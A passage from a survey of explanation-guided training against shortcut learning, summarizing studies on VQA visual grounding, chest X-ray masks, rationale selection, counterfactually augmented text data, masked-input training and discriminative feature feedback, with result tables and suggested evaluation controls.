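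Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both experiments with three sets of maps that made no sense. The first reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most important. The second used random scores, and the third used new random scores in every pass through the training data. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

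| Maps | HINT, training | HINT, test | Self-critical, training | Self-critical, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain UpDn) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The choice of maps made no significant difference to test accuracy. Models trained on different maps also tended to get the same questions right.

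Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the maps acted as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, a model that fits the training data closely learns to answer "tennis" to "what sport" questions, which lowers its test accuracy. Anything that disturbs this fit can therefore help, whether or not it directs the model to the right part of the image. Every version lost between 8 and 14 points of training accuracy, which supports this explanation, since a model that had learned to use the image properly should have done well on both the training and test sets.

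To check, they built a regularizer that uses no maps:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. $P$ holds the model's scores for all possible answers, and $A$ holds the correct scores. The second term pushes every score toward zero, including the correct answer's. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

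It is less clear exactly how this weakens the shortcut. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that minimized the loss perfectly would just halve all its scores, without changing the top answer. The benefit probably comes from disturbing a network that has already learned the common answers.

The same fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5% on the ordinary VQA dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a gain of half a point on that dataset, but they had fine-tuned on the whole training set, including the examples without maps.

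Human maps had some effect on what the models used. The most influential region was more often one that people considered relevant with these maps than with the others. But for about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of the self-critical method's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

The experiments may also have underestimated what good maps can do. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the features a model receives for an image region often don't match what is there. If the features for a banana don't identify it as a banana, directing the model to that region can't help. Reich and Schultz found that visual grounding methods work much better when the test conditions correct for this mismatch.

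### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers often take attributions outside the relevant anatomy as a sign that a model will fail at other hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected this to be true and tested it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

One task, detecting an enlarged heart, used X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. The second task, detecting pneumonia, used the same reversal with X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The masks marked the central part of the image for the heart task and the signs of pneumonia for the pneumonia task.

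They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- The 2017 gradient penalty discourages the network from using pixels outside the mask.
- GradMask is a similar penalty on the difference between the scores of the two classes.
- Masked-input training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff gives the network the full image and a copy with those pixels shuffled, and penalizes differences between its internal representations of the two.
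- An adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart, and trains the first to prevent it.

In the table, the score is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.50. Overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the input gradients match the mask.

| Training | Heart, score | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, score | Pneumonia, overlap |
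| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masked input | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On the heart task, masked-input training gave the best score, although its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the score from 0.20 to 0.68 but lowered the overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but scored no better than guessing. But on artificial images with a planted shortcut in one corner, scores and overlap rose together. Testing only on planted shortcuts could therefore make attributions seem a more reliable guide than they are.

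Viviano and colleagues suggest that a shortcut in real images may not occupy a separate region, because X-rays from two hospitals can differ across the whole image, including inside the mask. A network can also learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to it elsewhere, so attributions outside the mask don't prove that it learned a shortcut there.

The masks sometimes hurt performance when there was no shortcut. When both sources were equally represented among sick and healthy patients, ActDiff lowered the heart score from 0.93 to 0.63. The improvements in the table were also partly due to choosing the settings on validation data with the same reversed shortcut as the test data. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and large shifts, all in medicine apart from the artificial images.

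### When agreement with people matters

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human maps can help with VQA after all. Their method combines four demands:

- The model should answer correctly when it gets only the important regions.
- It should be unsure when it gets only the unimportant ones.
- Its attributions to unimportant regions should be zero.
- Its other attributions should match the human map.

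Shifted tests for three datasets were made by changing how often each type of question occurred. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated images with exact maps of the regions relevant to each question, and the other two datasets have photographs. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
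| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Ying and colleagues take the last row as proof that VisFIS learns from the human maps. But random maps are harmful here, because they train the model to assign low confidence when it has the evidence and high confidence when it doesn't. The control with shuffled explanations in e-SNLI has the same problem. The comparison with hiding random regions is more convincing, because that method also regularizes the model without rewarding the wrong confidence. VisFIS beat that method by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, VisFIS gained only about one point over training on labels alone.

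Another analysis covered 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI, sorted by how faithful the model's explanation was, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was correct about 12.5% of the time when the explanation agreed least with the human map and about 90% of the time when it agreed most. Among the least faithful, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model does better when it actually uses the evidence people use.

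Measuring the plausibility and faithfulness of a model's explanations, or whether it relied on the important regions, didn't help to choose between models. Across about 100 models, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test. Adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness gave a correlation of 0.861, and adding measures of reliance on the important regions gave 0.852. Ying and colleagues therefore don't recommend such measures as a substitute for a shifted test.

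### Distracting sentences

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a two-step design like Carton and colleagues', in which one network selects text for another, helps a model ignore a misleading sentence added at test time. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the evidence for the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married.

Each type of model was trained with and without highlights. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the highlight was the sentence that contained the answer. The table gives accuracy, or F-score for SQuAD, before and after a distracting sentence was added.

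| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text, labels only | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Full text, with highlights | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Selected text, labels only | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selected text, with highlights | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Selecting text helped on FEVER, but highlights didn't make the selection more robust. Chen and colleagues stress that accuracy dropped further in the models trained with highlights, but this is mainly because those models started higher. Highlights improved accuracy on ordinary text, but when the text contained a distraction, models trained with them did about as well as the others.

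On MultiRC, highlights made the first network better at finding the human evidence, but they also raised the rate at which it selected the distracting sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. The network had probably learned to pick sentences that resemble the question, and the distracting sentences were designed to resemble it.

Training the first network not to select irrelevant sentences did help. Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and penalized the network for choosing them. On FEVER with the distracting sentence, this raised the accuracy of the model with highlights from 81.4% to 86.1%. The inserted sentences work like an irrelevance mask, but without requiring annotators.

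Selecting text can also introduce shortcuts. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that when the selecting network and the classifying network train together, the selecting network can create a spurious correlation in data that had none. For instance, if it happened to select commas from positive reviews and periods from negative ones, the classifying network could learn to classify reviews by punctuation.

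### Better results on other text datasets

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported the most favorable results for explanation-guided training on text. They trained models using three kinds of attribution and six ways of comparing attributions with human highlights, then tested the models on data from other sources.

The sentiment models were trained on short excerpts from film reviews. Accuracy on similar excerpts stayed near 94% in all versions. On long film reviews, accuracy was 89.8% without highlights and up to 96.7% with them, and on Yelp reviews it was 92.1% without them and up to 94.8% with them. The language inference models were trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, where the best version raised the F-score from 46.2 to 55.3.

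Results depended heavily on the method. With attributions from a separately trained network, accuracy on the long film reviews fell as low as 74.7%, and the MNLI score as low as 40.9. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the runs without highlights had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the long reviews, so picking the best of 18 versions exaggerates the gain. The model without highlights was also weak on language inference. Its F-score on e-SNLI was 76.2, while other researchers' models reached about 90, so highlights may have made up for poor training.

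Lists of positive and negative words often worked as well as highlights on individual reviews, as they had in 2010. The lists did worse on artificial tests of specific skills, such as handling negation and typing errors. Highlighting more examples didn't reliably raise accuracy. On the long film reviews, accuracy was 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the training examples, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them.

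Joshi and colleagues also estimated that 30 minutes of highlighting (16 highlights) helped about as much on reviews from other sources as 24 hours of labeling new examples (615 labels). Neither made a difference on another of their tests, in which models had to classify both a film review and an edited version with the opposite meaning. Models succeeded on 71.8% of the pairs before any extra annotation, 72.2% after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labeling.

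Ghasemi Madani and Minervini provide the clearest example from text data of explanations improving while accuracy does not. They trained REFER on e-SNLI with and without the added losses for faithfulness and agreement with human highlights.

| Measure | Without added losses | With added losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with human highlights | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Sufficiency on HANS (lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.071 |
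| Accuracy on e-SNLI | 90.47% | 90.33% |
| Accuracy on MNLI | 74.65% | 74.10% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 67.09% | 66.06% |

REFER's explanations became much more like people's. They also became more faithful, even on HANS, by the sufficiency measure that training rewarded. But the model did no better on the HANS pairs, so there is no sign that it relied less on word overlap.

### Controls for a convincing study

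These results suggest several checks for any claim that rationales reduce reliance on shortcuts:

- Replace the human rationales with random ones. Shrestha and colleagues got the full improvement from random maps.
- Include a simple regularizer that needs no rationales. It doesn't mislead the model, as the random maps in VisFIS did.
- Try a cheap substitute, such as the nouns that Wu and Mooney took from questions and answers. If it works as well, people's reasons for individual examples add little.
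- Report training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy alongside the shifted test. The drops that Shrestha and colleagues found in both were the main sign that the models weren't using the images better.
- Judge success by accuracy on the shifted test, since Viviano and colleagues found that attributions can improve without it and the reverse.
- Choose the settings without using data in which the shortcut fails, or say that such data were available, as they were to Viviano and colleagues.
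- Give accuracy before and after the shift as well as the difference. The results of Chen and colleagues look worse for highlights if one compares only the drops.
- Use more than one shifted test. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, word lists helped on reviews from other sources but mostly not on the tests of specific skills.
- Train each version many times, because robustness can vary a lot between random seeds, as Ross and colleagues found with self-rationalization.
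- Check that the input contains the evidence the rationale points to, which Reich and Schultz found was often not the case in VQA.

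## Turning reasons into edited or masked training examples, 2018–2026

Training on attributions can change the attributions more than it changes the model. Researchers can instead build people's reasons into the training data. They can use a reason to label new examples, to edit a copy of an old example, or to remove everything except the evidence from a copy.

### Written explanations as labeling rules

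*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) turned explanations into rules that label other examples. In one task, a classifier had to decide from a news sentence whether two people were married. One sentence said that Joan Ridsdale got a large tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The explanation for labeling them as married was that "her husband" appears within three words of the second person's name. Once turned into a rule, this explanation can label thousands of sentences that nobody has read.

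Their system, BabbleLabble, has four steps:

1. **Parse.** A program with 200 hand-written templates translates each explanation into several candidate rules, since English is ambiguous. Each rule answers "true", "false" or "don't know".
2. **Filter.** The system drops rules that mislabel the example they came from, give every example the same label or duplicate another rule. If several rules from one explanation remain, it keeps the one that applies to the fewest examples.
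3. **Combine.** The remaining rules vote on each unlabeled sentence. A statistical model estimates how accurate each rule is from its agreements and conflicts with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.
4. **Train.** A logistic regression classifier learns from the resulting labels.

The table compares F-scores from 30 explanations with F-scores from different numbers of plain labels. The other two tasks were to judge from medical abstracts whether a chemical causes a disease and whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein.

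| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | – |
| Kinases and proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 | – | – |

Hancock and colleagues describe training with explanations as 5 to 100 times faster, but this compares the number of explanations with the number of labels. Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the speedup in annotation time was about half as large. Their system, BabbleLabble, also used thousands of unlabeled sentences that the label-only classifier couldn't learn from. In the chemical task, the explanations were existing computer rules translated into English, not an annotator's own reasons.

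The exact meaning of an explanation mattered little. When the researchers simulated a perfect parser by hand, the average F-score rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. One annotator's reason was that "husband" comes right before the first person's name. A rule that correctly encoded this reason was 13.6% accurate, while a randomly altered version that checked before the second name was 66.2% accurate. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by pointing to useful words.

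*Teach me how to Label* (2021) describes a later system that uses a language model as the parser, which should let people phrase their reasons more freely.

None of this shows that the classifier relies less on shortcuts. The test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, and some explanations were themselves shortcuts. One annotator decided that two people weren't married because the sentence named more than two people and had "actor" or "actress" before one of them. The final classifier also reads the whole sentence, so it can learn features that no explanation mentions. For the chemical task it learned a sensible one, the phrase "could produce a", but it could learn a shortcut the same way.

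### Edits that reverse the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label became correct. Workers had to keep the reviews coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For example, one reviewer gave a film 3 stars out of 10 and complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie". In the edited version, the scene is one of the "wildest" and the film gets 8 stars.

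The contrast examples of 2007 deleted evidence, which made a label less certain. An edited review has a definite label, so any classifier can train on it. The edit also works against shortcuts without anyone naming them. If a word occurs $x_j$ times in a review with label $y$ (+1 or −1) and the worker leaves it alone, its total association with the label over the pair is

$$y\,x_j + (-y)\,x_j = 0$$

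In the original data, the word "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review. After editing, each review containing "horror" is paired with a version that keeps the word but has the opposite sentiment, so the word no longer predicts sentiment.

The table gives accuracy on original test reviews and on edited versions of them.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
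| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones, and doubling the number of original reviews barely helped. An SVM trained only on edited reviews failed on the original ones, because editing reverses the shortcuts along with the labels. For example, if most original reviews of horror films were negative, most of the edited ones are positive. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it was pretrained on text where these patterns don't hold.

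In another test, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. An SVM trained on this text still classified 57.8% of complete test reviews correctly, and a recurrent neural network got 60.2% right, while BERT got 49.2%.

Edited test reviews are a fairly easy test for a model trained on edits by the same workers, who may have favored certain words, so reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. Kaushik and colleagues compared five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, keeping the number of training reviews the same. Replacing half of the original training reviews with edited ones improved 14 of the 15 results. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

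Workers also edited SNLI examples, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 60.2% of the ordinary test labels right after training on 8,300 plain examples, but only 44.0% after training on the same number of examples, most of them edited. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.7% right. With the same change in training data, the accuracy of BERT, which saw both sentences, rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on the ordinary test.

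Revising took more work than highlighting. A review took about five minutes and a sentence about four, and the study cost $10,778.14.

### Noise inside and outside the edited passages

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the passages people edit really are the evidence that holds up elsewhere. They reasoned from a simple linear model with a real cause $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$:

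$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1$$

The shared factor $z$ makes the shortcut predictive, although only $x_1$ determines $y$. Suppose $z$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent with variance 1, and the model sees $x_1$ only with added noise of variance $s$. The best weights are then

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

Without noise, the model does not use the shortcut. When $s = 3$, both weights are 1/3. If $x_1$ is already somewhat noisy, adding noise to $x_2$ has the opposite effect and makes the model depend more on the real cause.

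So replacing the edited words with random ones during training should lower accuracy most on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should lower accuracy on film reviews but raise it on text from other sources. The table shows accuracy after training on original reviews with these replacements.

| Words replaced in training | SVM, film | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film | BERT, Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
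| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| All edited words | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| 30% of the other words | 86.9% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| All other words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. It did slightly better on Yelp than with the full text, even when random words replaced every word the workers had left alone. BERT behaved as predicted only with small amounts of noise. Its Yelp accuracy fell by 13.6 points when all those words were replaced, possibly because text made mostly of random words is very unlike the language BERT learned in pretraining.

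Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with the words that a neural network attended to instead of the words that people had edited. Replacing all of these words lowered the SVM's accuracy on Yelp only to 75.9%, and replacing all the other words lowered it to 74.4%. The human edits were a much better guide to the evidence that transferred. They also tried four programs that rewrite positive text as negative and vice versa. SVMs trained with the programs' output scored between 67.8% and 81.3% on Yelp, compared with 85.6% for human edits and 81.9% for the same number of original reviews.

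### Edits that cover only some of the evidence

The results for language inference held up less well. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 edited and original pairs, on 8,300 plain SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that had been edited. They ran each version 20 times and tested it on MNLI.

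The edited set was better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the plain set of the same size. The improvement over the originals may have come simply from more varied text. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 21,500 in the originals and about 60,200 in the plain set. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, as another study found, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

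One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct answer. Models trained with edits did worse on this test than models trained on the plain set or the 1,700 originals.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can happen. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something. A worker turns the entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" now occurs once with each label, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. But the number of children is real evidence, since changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. The edits therefore cancel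 out anyword the worker leaves unchanged, whether it is a shortcut or real evidence. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that if the edits cover too little of the real evidence, the model does worse on shifted data than it would have without them.

They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

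| Training data | Changed words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Changed words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Changed phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions by more than four points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on changed phrases transferred best, probably because this type includes many single-word changes. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of pairs fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose.

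Training on edited examples gave better MNLI results than training on plain SNLI pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The edits also helped less with a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

The workers' habits created shortcuts, as they had when workers wrote SNLI. Adding the edits made negation words in a hypothesis an even stronger sign of contradiction. On MNLI pairs where such a word appears but the label isn't contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on plain pairs and 55.7% after training with edits. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment. On the HANS pairs where high overlap doesn't mean entailment, models trained either way scored below 10%.

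Film reviews probably did better because a worker has to alter most of the opinions in a review to reverse it, so the edits cover most of the evidence. But changing one fact is often enough to turn an entailment into a contradiction, which makes the rest of the pair look irrelevant.

### Edits by language models

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write reviews with the opposite sentiment that resemble the originals but may differ from them considerably. In some settings, training on these reviews worked better than training on human edits. This is consistent with Joshi and He's explanation that narrow edits are the problem, although looser edits also give less control over what stays the same.

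*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the shortcut rather than the reason. It finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label, then has a language model make small changes to the premise so that the same phrase also occurs with another label. Several language models check the results. The method needs no human editors, but it can only address shortcuts that appear as two-word phrases tied to a label.

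*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model edits an answer to make it better or worse in one relevant respect. Because the edit may also change something irrelevant, the method adds pairs of answers labeled as ties. Each pair consists of two answers that differ in quality, attached to a question that neither addresses. The reward model should then learn that the remaining differences don't matter by themselves. Joshi and He's edited data had no such examples to correct for accidental changes.

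### Showing a model only the evidence

Masked-input training requires only a highlight and a way to hide the rest of the input, so nobody has to write new examples. In the chest X-ray study by Viviano and colleagues, it gave the best score on the heart task but did not bring attributions any closer to the mask.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, compared masked-input training with attribution penalties on three kinds of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs in varying sizes, angles and positions, and trained networks to recognize the clothing. Because they made the images themselves, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing.

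Three of the four datasets had a shortcut, which was either a colored square in the upper left corner, the type of photograph in the background, or a color tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and in 10% of the shifted test images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Each dataset had 20,000 training images.

The researchers trained two networks, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer already pretrained on ImageNet. They added one of four terms to the ordinary loss, all taken from VisFIS:

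| Term | Loss | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | $\text{CE}(f(x_e),\, y)$ | Rewards the correct answer when only the clothing is visible |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_u),\, \text{uniform})$ | Penalizes confidence when the clothing is hidden |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi \odot (1-E) \rVert_1$ | Penalizes attributions outside the clothing |
| Alignment | $1 - \cos(\xi,\, E)$ | Rewards attributions that match the outline of the clothing |

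Here $x_e$ is the image with only the clothing left, $x_u$ is the image with the clothing covered, $\xi$ is the input gradient converted to a map of positive scores, and $E$ is the mask of the clothing. CE is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability. The first two terms change the network's input, and the last two act on its attributions.

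Training on the clothing alone (sufficiency) raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 points on average. The attribution terms raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. The uncertainty term rarely helped. Combining all four improved some results with the colored square, but was less reliable than sufficiency alone and often greatly reduced accuracy on the ordinary test.

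To see what the networks were using, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. Sufficiency gave the most consistent shift toward the clothing, especially with the colored square and with backgrounds that matched the class in 95% of the training images. It also helped most on the shifted test in these conditions, so the gains seem to reflect a real change in what the network relied on.

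Sufficiency gives the network extra images to learn from, but general regularization is an unlikely explanation for its benefit, because it brought no notable gain on the dataset without a shortcut. A control with random masks would still have been worth including, since random masks had worked as well as human ones in visual question answering.

### Why the color tint was harder to remove

Hiding everything except the clothing removes the square and the photograph but leaves the clothing's tint. The masked example therefore still pairs the shortcut with the label it predicts. Attribution penalties have the same problem, as they did with the colored digits in the study by Rieger and colleagues.

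Masking can remove a shortcut from a training example, but it doesn't contradict the shortcut. An edited review pairs "horror" with the opposite label, whereas a masked image only shows the clothing without the square. A network could still learn to use the square when it is present and the clothing when it is missing. This may be why the gains were modest even with exact masks.

### Lower accuracy on the ordinary test

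Several of the improvements on the shifted test came with lower accuracy on the ordinary test, where the shortcut still works. If the square matches the class 95% of the time, a network that uses only the square gets 95% of the ordinary test right and 10% of the shifted test. A network that switches to the clothing misclassifies some ordinary test images that it could have classified correctly from the square.

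### Agreement with people as a target

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it directly. Researchers wanted networks to use the clothing, and took agreement between attributions and the mask as a sign that they did. When researchers added this agreement to the loss, it rose without a matching change in what the networks used. The rise was clearest in attributions based on gradients, the kind used in training, and weaker in attributions computed by hiding parts of the image.

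They also measured faithfulness, by changing pixels in order of their attribution and recording when the prediction flipped. Faithfulness didn't reliably rise with accuracy or agreement. With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. With the strongest version of the square, the combined terms moved the attributions onto the clothing and the network's behavior toward it, but faithfulness still fell, apparently because the attributions had moved further than the behavior.

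### Limits of the benchmark

For each method and dataset, the main results use whichever of five strengths did best on the shifted test. An appendix describes tuning on validation data instead. Picking the best of five can make a useless method look slightly helpful, so the 1.6-point gain from the attribution terms is more doubtful than the 4.8-point gain from masking. The combined version may also have done worse than it could have because the researchers chose the strength of each term separately.

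The shortcuts were also artificial, and real masks are rarely exact. One way to avoid needing human masks is to use the network's own predictions to select what to hide. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered the regions whose removal pushed a network toward a wrong class, then trained it to give the right answer from what was left. They report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a version made up of drawings and other renditions. But their method hides whatever the network depends on most, which may be a shortcut or the best evidence in the picture, and distinguishing them requires a reason supplied by a person.

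## When explanations help more than extra labels, 2018–2025

A human explanation is worth collecting only if extra labels would not do the same job. The number of labels needed depends on how often the shortcut and the true cause disagree. If they agree on 95% of examples, about one example in 20 will count against a rule based on the shortcut. The chance of drawing $n$ examples without any such conflict is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 59$. If the shortcut and the true cause always agree, no number of labels can distinguish them.

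| Agreement | Conflicts per 1,000 labels | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 29 |
| 95% | 50 | 59 |
| 99% | 10 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

One explanation that names the true cause would settle the question in every row, provided the learner can use it.

The last column is a minimum, because it assumes a learner that drops a rule after one counterexample. Neural networks can learn a rule despite many more. BERT learned the word-overlap rule even though it held for only 89% of the relevant examples in the MNLI training data. Labeling errors raise the numbers further, since a single counterexample could be an annotator's mistake.

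### Asking what sets two examples apart

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) calculated how many mistakes a learner can make if a teacher explains each one. In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a "mammal" and names a similar animal from earlier rounds, a horse. The teacher corrects the label to "fish" and names a feature that distinguishes a seahorse from a horse, "lives in water". The feature doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and this one doesn't, because some mammals live in water too.

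The method assumes that the data fall into $m$ groups, such as land mammals and bony fish, and that everything in a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, there must be a feature that is true of one whole group and false of the other. The learner doesn't know the groups. It keeps a list of rules and a default answer. If the first animal was a horse, learning might continue like this:

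1. A seahorse matches no rule, so the learner gives the default answer, "mammal". After the correction it adds the rule that animals that live in water are fish.
2. A dolphin matches this rule, so the learner answers "fish". The teacher says it is a mammal and names "breathes air" as the difference from a seahorse. The rule now covers only animals that live in water and don't breathe air.
3. The next dolphin matches no rule and gets the default answer, which is correct.

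Every mistake adds one condition to one rule, and the list never has more than one rule for each of the $m$ groups. A rule starts with one condition, and each further condition permanently excludes one of the other $m-1$ groups, so no rule has more than $m$ conditions. The learner therefore makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, or 100 with ten groups, even if there are infinitely many features. In the worst case it makes at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes, or 36 with ten groups, so the upper bound is fairly close to the worst case.

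In a demonstration with 101 animals, seven labels and 21 yes-or-no features, the learner made 14 mistakes and then no more. The teacher was a program that chose at random among the features that distinguished the two animals being compared, so a person might have done better.

As with explanation-based generalization in the 1980s, the rules can contain a shortcut only if the person supplying the reasons includes it. But that person does much of the work of producing the model, and a reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* objected that the method seems to shift all of it to the user.

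The original guarantee also requires a teacher who never makes mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) showed that learning is possible with an imperfect teacher, again with a limit on the learner's mistakes that doesn't depend on the number of features. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studied the approach in a more general framework.

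### Shrinking the set of possible models

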